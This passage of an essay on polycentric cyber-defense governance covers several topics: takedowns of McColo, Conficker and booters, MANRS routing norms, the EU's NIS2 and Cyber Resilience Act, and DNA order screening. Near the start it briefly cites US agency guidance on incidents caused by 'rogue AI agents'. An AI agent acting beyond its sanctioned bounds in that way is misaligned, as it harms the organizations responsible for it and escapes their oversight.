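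Attackers would try to abuse such a system by sending false requests to shut down innocent websites. This makes FIRST's encryption keys and admission checks more valuable, because a computer can verify that a message came from a member. That check doesn't detect whether someone has broken into the member's systems, so a team would still need to limit how many blocks any one partner could request.

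Each team also needs someone with the authority to make the decision. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that confusion about who may decide or escalate can cause delays as damaging as technical weaknesses. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents caused by rogue AI agents, including how to prepare for and report them. Guidance like this helps only if organizations rehearse it. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organizations in a survey by ISACA, a professional association, had not run any exercises for AI incidents. Many of them may not discover that nobody on the night shift can approve a disconnection until a foreign team asks for one.

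## Penalizing careless defenders and disrupting attackers

A hosting company may ignore a response team's request to switch off a criminal's server because it is too careless to bother or because it is knowingly doing business with the criminal. People speak of "sanctions" in both cases, but a penalty works only on the careless company. To stop a criminal, defenders have to take away tools such as servers and domain names.

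### The penalties that peers can impose

The farmers of Castellón could fine each other. Organizations that defend networks rarely have that right, but they can still withdraw something that a careless partner wants.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | What the careless organization loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Anyone | Nothing yet | Easy to ignore |
| Public criticism | Anyone with evidence | Reputation | Little effect on companies the public has never heard of |
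| Blocklisting | Any network that uses the list | Its email stops arriving | Also hurts innocent customers of the same company |
| Worse insurance terms | Its insurer | Money, or its cover | The insurer has to check what the customer says |
| Loss of membership | An association | Warnings, contacts and a mark of quality | Can leave it less secure than before |
| Refusal to carry traffic | The carriers that connect it | Its whole connection | The carrier loses a paying customer |

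Blocklisting is the most polycentric of these penalties. An organization such as Spamhaus publishes the addresses of computers that send spam, and each email provider decides for itself whether to reject mail from them. The penalty is heavy only if many providers trust the list, which gives its publisher a reason to be accurate. But a few companies, such as browser makers and the largest email providers, have so many users that they can impose conditions on others almost alone.

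An insurer can refuse to cover a hospital until the hospital requires users to give a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to have this protection throughout its systems. The customer agreed to the cancellation. But Travelers only learned of the problem after an attack, so the penalty came too late to prevent it.

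### MANRS and the habits of its members

FIRST suspended teams based on where they came from, so its suspensions provide little evidence about whether penalties make members more careful. Internet routing is a better test because researchers can observe much of what each network does.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The protocol they use can't check these announcements. If a network announces a bank's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, traffic meant for the bank may go there instead. Operators can prevent this by recording which network may announce which addresses, and by discarding announcements that contradict the records. But *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) points out that the harm usually falls on a provider's customers rather than the provider itself. Providers therefore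 have too little reason to pay for prevention.

In 2014 a group of operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) to change this. An internet provider that joins must keep valid records for at least 90% of the routes it announces, check its customers' announcements and keep its contact details current. Blocking traffic that has forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood websites, is optional for ordinary providers but compulsory for cloud companies.

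On paper, MANRS has a full set of graduated sanctions. A nine-member committee oversees the checks on applicants, hears appeals and can recommend suspending or expelling members that fall short, according to slides by Robachevsky (2022). The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) described MANRS's new statistics service as a way to name and shame careless operators. But by 2022 the Internet Society, the nonprofit that then hosted MANRS, published only combined figures and declined to name the operators that were falling short. It told operators privately, in monthly reports, how they were doing.

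Du and colleagues compared members with other networks in May 2022. They relied mainly on RPKI, the system of signed routing records that had seen weak demand a few years earlier.

| Measure | Members | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Address space covered by signed records | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| Small networks with valid signed records for all their routes | 61% | 25% |
| Medium networks with valid signed records for all their routes | 41% | 24% |
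| Medium networks that passed on no announcements contradicting signed records | 91% | 92% |
| Highest share of such announcements passed on by any large network | 1.1% | 6.4% |

MANRS members kept better records of their own routes than non-members did, but medium-sized members were no better at stopping other networks' bad announcements. About 95% of member providers met the requirement on records, and 83% met the requirement to filter customers' announcements, but the second figure includes networks that had no announcements to pass on. Without those networks, 301 of 435 members (69%) met the filtering requirement, and none of the 24 large members did. Most large members came close, since at the median only 2.5% of the customer announcements they passed on broke the rules. A later update, *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023), reported that 85% of members met both requirements.

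Joining may not have caused the difference. Careful networks are more likely to join. The members' lead also grew after 2020 largely because cloud companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare joined with many signed routes. An organization can also choose which of its networks to enroll, and 30% of member organizations had left some out.

Du and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Matthew Luckie and colleagues, which found no evidence that members were more likely than others to block forged sender addresses. Free riding would lead us to expect this, because a network protects itself by signing its records but protects other networks by blocking forged traffic.

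Some members fell short because they lacked information. Du and colleagues contacted six organizations with faulty records, and five replied. Two fixed the problem and three began investigating. People at two of the five hadn't heard of the monthly reports, and the other three wanted clearer instructions in them. A better warning would probably help such members more than a threat. But 35 member networks were below the standard on records throughout the three months the researchers examined, and a private report that nobody follows up gives them little reason to change.

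Expulsion is also a weak threat against the largest members. China Telecom alone announced about 4% of the internet's addresses when it joined. If MANRS expelled a member of that size, it would lose influence over a substantial part of the internet while depriving the company only of a badge.

### The disconnection of McColo

Carriers can impose a much harsher penalty by disconnecting a customer, as they did with McColo, a hosting company in California. McColo's customers included people selling fake medicines and the controllers of six major botnets, which sent much of the world's spam. Spamhaus, a blocklist operator, says in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had been raising the alarm about McColo for several years. Then the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew their service on November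 11, 2008 (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). They needed no court order because McColo was their customer.

Spam fell at once, by 70% according to Google's review of the year, *2008* (2009), and by about 60% according to Spamhaus. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought this was mostly because some people counted spam only after a blocklist had removed most of it. Clayton's data from a British internet provider support this explanation, since mail rejected because the sender was on a blocklist fell by more than spam as a whole. People whose provider already used a good blocklist would therefore have noticed less of a change.

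Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller that connected it through another carrier, Telia. The botnets began sending spam again, and Telia cut McColo off within hours. Keeping a company offline is a weakest-link task, because the company needs only one willing carrier to reconnect.

The botnets' owners soon recovered without McColo. Spam began to rise again after two weeks, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that it had returned to its old volume by the second half of March. Google measured growth of 1.2% a day in early 2009. At that rate, spam that had fallen by 70% would take about 100 days to recover, which roughly fits the return to its old volume in March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions sending spam had sent less, but that the total had returned to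 its previous level.

If spam fell by 70% and then rose steadily for four months, the world avoided about six weeks' worth of it. This was an excellent result for canceling two contracts, but it was hard to repeat. Google suspected that spammers were now building sturdier botnets, or running them below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to another host. In June 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission had a court shut down another host, 3FN, and spam recovered in less than a month. When Real Host, a provider in Latvia, lost its connection that August, spam fell by 38%, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009). Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam recovered in two days.

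These cases don't fit Ostrom's idea of graduated sanctions very well. McColo received warnings for years and then lost all its internet connectivity, with no penalties in between. Carriers could impose smaller penalties, such as blocking a single server or refusing new business, but these would probably work only on a host that wanted to keep honest customers.

### How the Conficker Working Group blocked the worm

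McColo's disconnection also let defenders try the method they later used against Conficker. Srizbi was one of the botnets that lost their control servers, and its infected computers then looked for new instructions at a series of domain names. The security firm FireEye worked out the names and registered them before Srizbi's owners could. After about two weeks the cost became too high for FireEye to continue, and the owners regained control.

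Conficker, a worm, began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that about 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January. At least five million became infected. The Conficker Working Group set out to register or block the domain names that the worm checked for instructions before its author could use them. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's formula produced a new list of 250 names each day, and an infected computer would install a program from any of them if the program carried the author's digital signature. The defenders pointed the names they registered at "sinkholes", servers that recorded which computers made contact and sent them no instructions.

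The author needed only one name, so the defenders had to block them all. With a 99.99% success rate, they would still have missed one about every 40 days. ICANN waived its fees so that they wouldn't run out of money, as FireEye had.

Through human error, the group still missed one domain name on March 10, 2009, and another on March 17, which let the worm's author move nearly a million computers to a new version. From April 1, that version would generate 50,000 names a day in more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national. Each computer would try only 500 of those names, so with one missed name the author could reach about 1% of the computers each day, or up to 10,000.

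The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. ICANN couldn't order them to help because national registries generally have no formal relationship with it, according to SecurityWeek. Some said they needed a court order to block a name that someone already owned, a few said their national rules forbade the plan, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Even so, the vast majority cooperated. China's registry had already agreed to block its names, more readily than the group expected. On April 1 the group had blocked all the names, and nothing happened.

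A week later the author got around the block. The new version also let infected computers pass programs directly to each other, and he used this to install fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, for $50 to $100 each. The older versions couldn't receive commands this way, so millions of other infected computers remained out of his reach.

The review relied mainly on interviews with 15 members of the group, who also commented on the draft, so it may be kinder than an outsider's review would have been. According to the review, the group's biggest success was keeping the botnet's author from controlling it, although he didn't seem to have tried his hardest. The group thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

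Members also described the limits of relying on volunteers. One said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because people would quit. Many had full-time jobs elsewhere, and several mentioned burnout. The review recommends hiring two or three people to keep track of the work, and setting up a leadership team with a formal way to make decisions. By late March at least 300 people were on the group's mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was one of them.

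### Six years of cleanup

Blocking the domain names did not remove the worm from infected computers. Several countries had set up national centers to help remove such infections, typically by passing sinkhole data to internet providers, which were supposed to warn customers and help them clean their machines. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tested whether these centers sped up the removal of Conficker.

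They used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 and fitted a curve to the number of infections in each of 62 countries. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after their peak, so halving them took about 18 months. The rate was 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Countries with a national center did no visibly better on how fast the worm spread, how many computers it reached or how quickly it disappeared. The difference in cleanup rates had a *p*-value of 0.54, so chance alone would often produce one at least that large. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years.

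The test had only seven countries with cleanup programs, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Germany's center also opened in 2010, after much of the German response to Conficker. But Asghari and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the centers were dealing with the wrong networks, since most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers. Participants in the German and Dutch programs said they had passed the data on, so the providers may not have acted on it. Some may have judged that cleaning up a worm nobody controlled wasn't worth the expense.

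That judgment overlooked a wider danger, which is that computers still infected with Conficker were evidently open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent and serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter day-by-day comparison, which reduces the distortion from changing addresses, still gave 6%.

Differences between countries in software piracy and general computer development explained 78% of the variation in how widely Conficker spread. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so Asghari and colleagues recommend delivering security fixes to everyone, whether or not they have paid. They also suggest that future programs commit providers to act on sinkhole data. This could better protect customers without requiring them to read warnings, which two North American providers told the researchers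 some customers had repeatedly ignored.

### How long police takedowns last

The effects of police operations don't necessarily outlast those of private ones, even though police can seize servers, freeze money and arrest people. The best measurements concern "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2018, the FBI seized the domain names of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of them was back among the world's million most popular websites three days later, under a name registered in June and held in reserve, and that customers' old passwords still worked.

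Police in several countries began a larger campaign in December 2022, which also used fake booter sites to mislead customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) measured the results using millions of attack records. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for at most about six weeks, and a second wave had little effect. Booters that returned under new names lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, so the seizures hurt individual businesses even though the overall market recovered.

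In May 2025, Microsoft and police forces acted against Lumma, a program that criminals rent to steal passwords. Microsoft used a court order to seize about 2,300 domain names. By July, the security company Trend Micro was seeing about as many targeted accounts as before, so the effect lasted roughly two months.

StealC, a similar program, had a similar history in 2026. In June, European and national police froze money and servers and recovered 27 million stolen logins in an action against StealC and two other networks (Fadilpašić, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*, 2026). StealC was a target again on November 12 (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026), in an action that involved nine countries and seized 235 servers (Zorz, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*,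 2026). StealC had therefore either returned within five months or never fully stopped. The November action also targeted Gootloader, which spread through hacked websites, and police and their partners cleaned 681 sites (Politie, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*, 2026).

| Target | Who acted | First effect | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Two carriers | Spam down 60–70% | About four months |
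| Real Host, 2009 | Network operators | Spam down 38% | Two days |
| Booters, 2022 | Police in several countries | Attacks down 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
| Lumma, 2025 | Microsoft, courts and police | 2,300 domain names lost | About two months |
| StealC, 2026 | Police in several countries | Servers and money frozen | Less than five months |

These figures suggest that taking away equipment has a temporary effect whoever does it, as long as the owners remain free and replacements are cheap. They don't prove that private action works as well as police action, because the targets and measurements differ. AI could shorten criminals' recovery further by helping them rewrite their programs and set up new servers.

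A more promising case resembles the response to Conficker, but with police involved from the start. On August 31, 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted Sality, a 23-year-old botnet that had controlled up to a million machines at its peak. The infected machines communicated directly with each other, so there was no central server to seize. Investigators instead redirected their traffic to a sinkhole with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* that American authorities also seized domain names. Three months is too short to tell whether the botnet will stay down.

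### What private defenders can do without courts and police

Private defenders were most effective when they already controlled something the attacker needed. McColo's carriers could end its contract, and the registries could withhold domain names. Private defenders could also act quickly. The Conficker group formed and began blocking domain names across countries within weeks, while police in those countries would have needed far longer to make formal requests to each other.

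But cooperation wasn't enough to identify Conficker's author. Members of the group considered that a job for the police, and some were unsure how they could help without becoming part of a court case. In 2011, the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business. Private disconnections can even hinder police investigations. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's sudden disappearance had set back investigations of McColo's customers.

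Private defenders also can't clean a stranger's computer. The people running the Conficker sinkholes could see which machines were infected, but altering them without their owners' permission would be a crime in many countries. In April 2021, an American court allowed the FBI to delete attackers' tools from hundreds of email servers whose owners hadn't removed them, but a volunteer group couldn't obtain such an order.

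Even blocking names raised a question of authority. The worm's formula sometimes produced the name of a real website, including one owned by Southwest Airlines. When the group couldn't confirm that a site was legitimate, registries took it down without approval from any regulator. According to the review, they made few mistakes and quickly restored the affected sites. But the owners had to appeal to the same people who had shut them down, and they might have been less obliging to a competitor or a critic.

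## What higher levels must supply, and how the layers fail

The volunteers who fought Conficker still needed the police and the courts for some jobs. Ostrom's eighth design principle, nesting, covers such cases by having small units do what they can and pass the rest up to larger ones.

### What to pass up and what to keep

A group of 20 hospitals that share warnings and specialists can run most of its own affairs, but it will do badly without outside help in a few areas, including minimum standards and disputes with outsiders. The group can set rules for its members, but an intruder may come in through a billing company or a clinic that never joined, so somebody else has to set a minimum that covers nonmembers too. The hospitals can also settle disputes among themselves, but if they accuse a software company of hiding a flaw, neither side can judge the case fairly.

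Money is harder to raise locally when the weakest hospital is also the poorest, but a government can make everyone contribute. The clearest case for a higher level is force, because hospitals have no right to seize a criminal's server and few people would want to give them that right.

The hospitals should keep the work that depends on knowing their own systems, because a ministry can't tell which old computer runs the only scanner in the building. Staff also need the power to disconnect a machine without asking permission. *Governing Complexity* (2017), a text on polycentricity, describes how local groups form wider networks to cooperate, cope with conflicts and share lessons. *Polycentric Governance as a Practical Strategy for Balanced Policing* warns that higher levels should not crowd out what people organize for themselves.

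Nesting also saves effort. If 27 countries each had 20 hospitals, keeping every hospital in direct contact with every other would take 145,530 relationships. If each hospital dealt only with its national team, and the teams dealt with each other, 891 would be enough. But a warning between hospitals in different countries would then pass through two teams, and either could delay or lose it.

### When many centers work as a system

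A country can have all these layers and still be badly governed. Flint, Michigan, and New York City both supply drinking water under federal law, overseen by state and local authorities. New York's system is widely admired. Flint switched to river water in 2014, while a state-appointed manager was running the city, and state officials didn't require the treatment that keeps old pipes from releasing lead. Federal officials learned of the problem the next year and were slow to act.

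Carlisle and Gruby (2019), in *Polycentric Systems of Governance*, separate what makes a system polycentric from what makes it work. Their definition is close to Vincent Ostrom's. They then list conditions that make such a system more likely to adapt, to suit the resource it governs and to survive the failure of one part:

- The centers use different kinds of institutions.
- They exist at different levels and in different jurisdictions.
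- Their authority extends as far as the problem does.
- Generally accepted rules and norms guide what they do.
- They have links across levels through which they can deliberate and learn.
- Somebody can hold them to account.
- They have both formal and informal ways to settle conflicts.

Flint had multiple levels of government but lacked accountability, because residents couldn't vote out the manager. Worldwide cyber defense most clearly lacks authority with enough reach, since no government has power over every attacker or software maker. Carlisle and Gruby built their model from earlier research on the commons and offer it as theory, so it's better to treat their list as questions to ask about a system than as proven requirements.

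### The European Union's layers

The European Union comes close to meeting these conditions on paper. Its main cybersecurity law, NIS2, is a directive adopted in 2022 that sets minimum security standards in 18 sectors, including hospitals, energy and transport.

| Layer | Members | Main work | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National response teams (CSIRTs) | At least one in each of the 27 member states | Take reports, send warnings and help victims | Have no authority abroad |
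| CSIRTs Network | The national teams and the team that serves EU institutions | Swap technical details about attacks | Can't give a team orders |
| EU-CyCLONe | National officials who manage cyber crises | Build a shared picture of a large attack and prepare choices for ministers | Leaves political decisions to ministers |
| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Supports both networks and runs a reporting platform | Can't command national teams |
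| European Commission and Court of Justice | EU officials and judges | Take governments to court if they don't carry out EU law | Can't run a country's response |

Suppose attackers break into a Belgian hospital through a flaw in a records program made by a German company. The response should go roughly like this:

1. The hospital disconnects the affected machines and warns the Belgian authorities within 24 hours. It owes them a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final one a month later.
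2. The Belgian team helps the hospital and alerts the other national teams through the CSIRTs Network.
3. The company, once it learns of the attack, reports the flaw to the German team and ENISA through a shared platform. The German team passes the report to teams in other countries where the program is on sale.
4. If hospitals in several countries start to fail, officials in EU-CyCLONe compare the damage and advise their ministers.
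5. The Belgian authorities later check whether the hospital met the minimum standard, and can order it to make repairs.

Member states keep almost all the power to give orders, and under the EU treaties they remain responsible for their own national security. The higher levels mostly supply information and common minimum standards.

NIS2 gives national authorities graduated sanctions much like those Ostrom described. They can start with a warning, then issue binding instructions, and finally impose fines. For the most important organizations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The sponsored article *Les 15 000 entreprises qui découvriront NIS 2 après le vote* (FW.MEDIA, 2026) uses the 2% figure to urge French companies to prepare.

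### Late governments

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country had until October 17, 2024 to pass its own law implementing it. Only six of the 27 countries had done so by January 2025, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026) reported that all but four had done so by May 2026, after Luxembourg's law took effect.

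The Commission also punishes late governments in steps. Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* reports that Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands received formal letters in November 2024 and sterner ones, called reasoned opinions, in May 2025. In July 2026 the Commission took all four to court and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties. The governments were almost 21 months late by then, whereas a hospital must report an attack within 24 hours.

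The threat seems to have some effect. The Dutch Senate passed its law the day before the Commission went to court, according to Passwork's *NIS2 compliance latest news* (2026), and the law was due to take effect in August. Ireland expected to finish by the end of 2026. The Record notes that governments rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law while the case is still running. The sums are also small for a country. The lump sum reported in The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) comes to about 50 cents per resident and is less than the maximum fine for a single large company.

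A dispute over one issue can delay a whole law. In October 2026, the French parliament again postponed its NIS2 cybersecurity bill, partly because of a disagreement over encryption (Boero, 2026, *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !*), much as an argument about social media held up the American law on information sharing. The National Assembly adopted the bill on November 17, and it will cover up to 15,000 organizations (Reynaud, 2026, *Loi Résilience et NIS2*). It would considerably strengthen the national cybersecurity agency. For example, the agency could make a hospital tell the public about an attack, or announce it directly (Loupia, 2026, *Projet de loi NIS 2*).

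The lawyer Pierre Desmarais reports in *Pour se préparer à NIS2, identifiez les points de friction!* (2026) that many French companies and their suppliers had already begun changing their security measures after national guidelines came out at the end of the winter. This is one lawyer's impression, but it suggests that a clear standard can do some good before anyone can enforce it. Desmarais also calls the French law almost obsolete on arrival, because the Commission had already proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026. The amendments are meant to make the rules clearer and easier to follow, and officials admit that this was part of the reason for the delays.

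The trouble extends to NIS2's sister directive, which covers the physical resilience of essential services. In April 2026 the Commission sued seven countries over it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*. France, Spain and the Netherlands were on both lists.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, from baby monitors to firewalls. Because it is a regulation, it applies in every member state without a national law. Its reporting rules took effect on schedule on September 11, 2026, and the rest take effect in December 2027.

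Manufacturers must now report flaws in their products that attackers are already using, and severe incidents that affect the security of those products. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable. An early warning is due within 24 hours and an initial assessment within 72. For a flaw, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The company files once, through a platform that sends the report to ENISA and to the response team of the country where the company is mainly based. That team passes it on to the other response teams.

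The platform was finished only just in time. On September 3, Brombach (2026) noted in *CRA Reporting* that it wasn't yet available. On September 14, Markovic (2026) found it running, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

While the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that quick reports to governments would create a tempting collection of unfixed flaws. As with the PHP embargo, the danger grows with the number of recipients. A report on a product sold in all 27 countries could reach 28 bodies, counting ENISA. Even if each had a 99% chance of keeping it secret, there would be a 25% chance of a leak. The final law lets the first team hold a report back in exceptional circumstances, which reduces the danger but leaves the other countries without a warning about a flaw that attackers are using.

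The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation, was on time, unlike NIS2, a directive. This favors setting common rules centrally when every country needs the same ones. But the comparison is a bit unfair. The Cyber Resilience Act has so far only required companies to fill in a form, while NIS2 requires governments to supervise thousands of organizations that run their own networks, and making it a regulation would not have supplied the inspectors to do this.

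There was good reason for common rules in any case. Under the weaker 2016 directive, each government decided for itself which organizations were essential. The Commission found in 2019 that one country had named 20 and another 10,897. NIS2 replaced most of this discretion with a rule based on an organization's sector and size.

So far the results concern laws and deadlines. It's too early to know whether either law has made European hospitals harder to break into, and the new platform has been open for less than three months.

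### Six ways the layers can go wrong

Delay is one of several faults that a polycentric system can develop without an outside enemy. In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel described six such "syndromes". Each grows out of features that supporters of polycentric governance like, and can cripple the system if nobody corrects it. Their example was US health policy, where federal programs, 50 states, employers, insurers and hospitals all make decisions.

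Structural inequities arise because taking part in many centers costs money. A drug company can send lobbyists to Congress and to every state capital, but the roughly 27 million Americans who had no health insurance in 2024 have no comparable lobby. In cyber defense, a large software company can attend every standards meeting, while a small clinic may not know they exist.

Incremental bias is a tendency to make small reforms instead of large ones, because many centers can each block a change that hurts them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was the biggest American health reform in decades, yet it kept employer insurance and the existing public programs and added new insurance markets beside them. Small steps are often wise, but they are dangerous when the threat changes quickly, as when a new AI model can find flaws that older ones missed.

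When a system is highly complex, nobody understands all of it, including the people in it. An American who changes jobs may have to change health insurers and then doctors. David Himmelstein and colleagues estimated in 2020 that administration took up 34% of US health spending, compared with 17% in Canada. In 2023, a US government council counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies.

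Deep structural fissures are lasting divisions between blocs that stop adjusting to each other. After the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the states split largely along party lines, and ten still hadn't expanded it in 2025. Russian and Western response teams have been similarly divided since 2022.

Coordination failures occur when centers that share a goal get in each other's way. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another and the federal government for the same ventilators and masks, which drove up prices without increasing the supply.

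The last syndrome is a lack of normative clarity, meaning that nobody has settled what the system is for. American health care, for example, has not settled whether care is a right or a purchase. Hospitals with emergency departments must examine and stabilize anyone who arrives, but a patient without insurance has no general right to the treatment that would have prevented the emergency. The French argument over encryption shows the same problem in security, since police want to read criminals' messages and defenders want nobody to be able to break in.

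The list is useful for diagnosis, but the health example can't show that polycentric governance causes these problems. Germany has more than 90 public health insurers and covers nearly everyone. National rules make insurance mandatory and move money from insurers with healthier members to those with sicker ones, so the difference may lie in what the higher level supplies.

### Power that the diagram hides

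A diagram of a polycentric system shows many governing bodies but gives little indication of which ones hold power. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to power in these systems, and that many of the systems are struggling to keep up with social and environmental change.

"The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance" distinguishes three types of power. Design power is the ability to write the rules. Pragmatic power is the ability of those who carry out the rules to bend, delay or ignore them. Framing power is the ability to decide how others see the problem. EU lawmakers had design power over NIS2, but 21 governments used pragmatic power, deliberately or not, when they failed to put it into national law by January 2025.

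A dispute over website certificates shows that formally equal members of a group can have unequal power. Certificates let a browser check that it has reached the real site, and a forum of browser makers and certificate companies votes on the rules for them. In 2019 the forum considered cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about a year, so that a stolen one would be useful for less time. Most of the certificate companies voted against the proposal, and it failed. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and the certificate companies had to comply because customers wouldn't buy certificates that a major browser rejected.

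Apple's decision was probably good for security, so hidden power can be useful. But the next decision may benefit only Apple, and the members who lost have nowhere to appeal. Of the conditions Carlisle and Gruby list, accountability is the one missing.

Growing complexity can also hide a decline in governance, as Morrison's 2017 history of the Great Barrier Reef found. The reef's dense network of authorities stayed in place while its effectiveness changed, so counting committees would not have revealed the problem.

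### Coordination costs, shifted blame and forum shopping

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how poor coordination can hamper the response to an emergency. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier and disrupted about 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so it wasn't clear at first who should lead. Some hospitals reported the attack to the local police and others to different national bodies. Staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones. A British security researcher working independently did more to stop the spread than any of these bodies, by registering a domain name that the malware checked before it ran.

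The national agency for NHS computers had earlier inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed. But monitoring had moved up to the national level without enforcement, so the agency had no power to make the trusts fix anything.

When several parties share a duty, each can blame the others. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. About 165 organizations may have been exposed. Snowflake said that its systems had not been breached and that the affected accounts lacked a second proof of identity besides the password. That was accurate, but Snowflake had not required a second proof, and critics thought it should have. Either side could have prevented the thefts, so each could argue for leaving the job to the other. Snowflake later made the extra check the default for new accounts, which assigns the job to the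 party that could do it once for everyone.

Forum shopping means taking a question to whichever body is likely to give the answer one wants. The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. Russia never joined, and objected to a provision that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without going through the other country's government. It proposed a new treaty at the United Nations instead. The General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in 2019 to start work on one, and adopted the text in 2024 over the objections of many human rights groups, who feared governments would use it for surveillance.

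The new treaty could help countries that were never comfortable with a European one. But police and prosecutors will now have to work with two sets of rules, and a government that dislikes a request under one may prefer to talk about the other. More generally, Morrison and colleagues (2023) write that adding venues can bring in more participants and more specialized knowledge but can also fragment a system's capacity to resolve conflicts.

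### Whether a single controller would do better

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that central systems have many of the same faults. Large ministries also have rival departments, powerful insiders and officials who blame each other. The US Office of Personnel Management could give orders to its own staff, and its inspector general had reported security weaknesses for years. Yet in 2015 it announced that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, a loss made larger because the records were kept in one place.

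This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a real polycentric system with an imaginary perfect controller. It is weaker on forum shopping and structural fissures, because both are harder to sustain when one authority makes the final decision. A controller can also decide who leads in an emergency, although the NHS would have needed to rehearse under either arrangement.

The evidence doesn't settle the argument. A systematic review by Baldwin and colleagues, *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023), found both good and bad outcomes. They call for long-term studies to learn why some systems perform well and others don't. Morrison likewise lists measuring the effects of unequal power over time as a significant research challenge. Most of this literature concerns forests, fisheries and water, and little of it covers security.

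NIS2's delays may help researchers study the law's effects, because countries adopted it at different times and researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. They could measure how quickly organizations in each country repair flaws that outsiders can detect over the internet, much as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten tracked the cleanup of Conficker. This would be better than simply counting reported attacks, which should rise when reporting becomes compulsory.

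## Screening DNA orders: a test of voluntary standards

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it to specification. Research on vaccines and gene therapy depends on this trade, but someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous virus. If one company fills that order, it hardly matters that the others would have refused. Screening DNA orders is therefore close to a weakest-link task, and the industry has done it under voluntary rules for most of its history.

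The danger became widely known in 2006, when a reporter for The Guardian bought a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Such a segment is generally harmless by itself. No one is yet known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

### What a careful company checks

A company that screens looks at both the customer and the order. It checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they appear on a sanctions list. Software then compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Most orders match nothing and go ahead. If there is a match, a specialist considers whether it matters and whether the customer has a good reason to want the material, as a vaccine laboratory might. The company can then ask for more documents, refuse the order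 or report it to the authorities.

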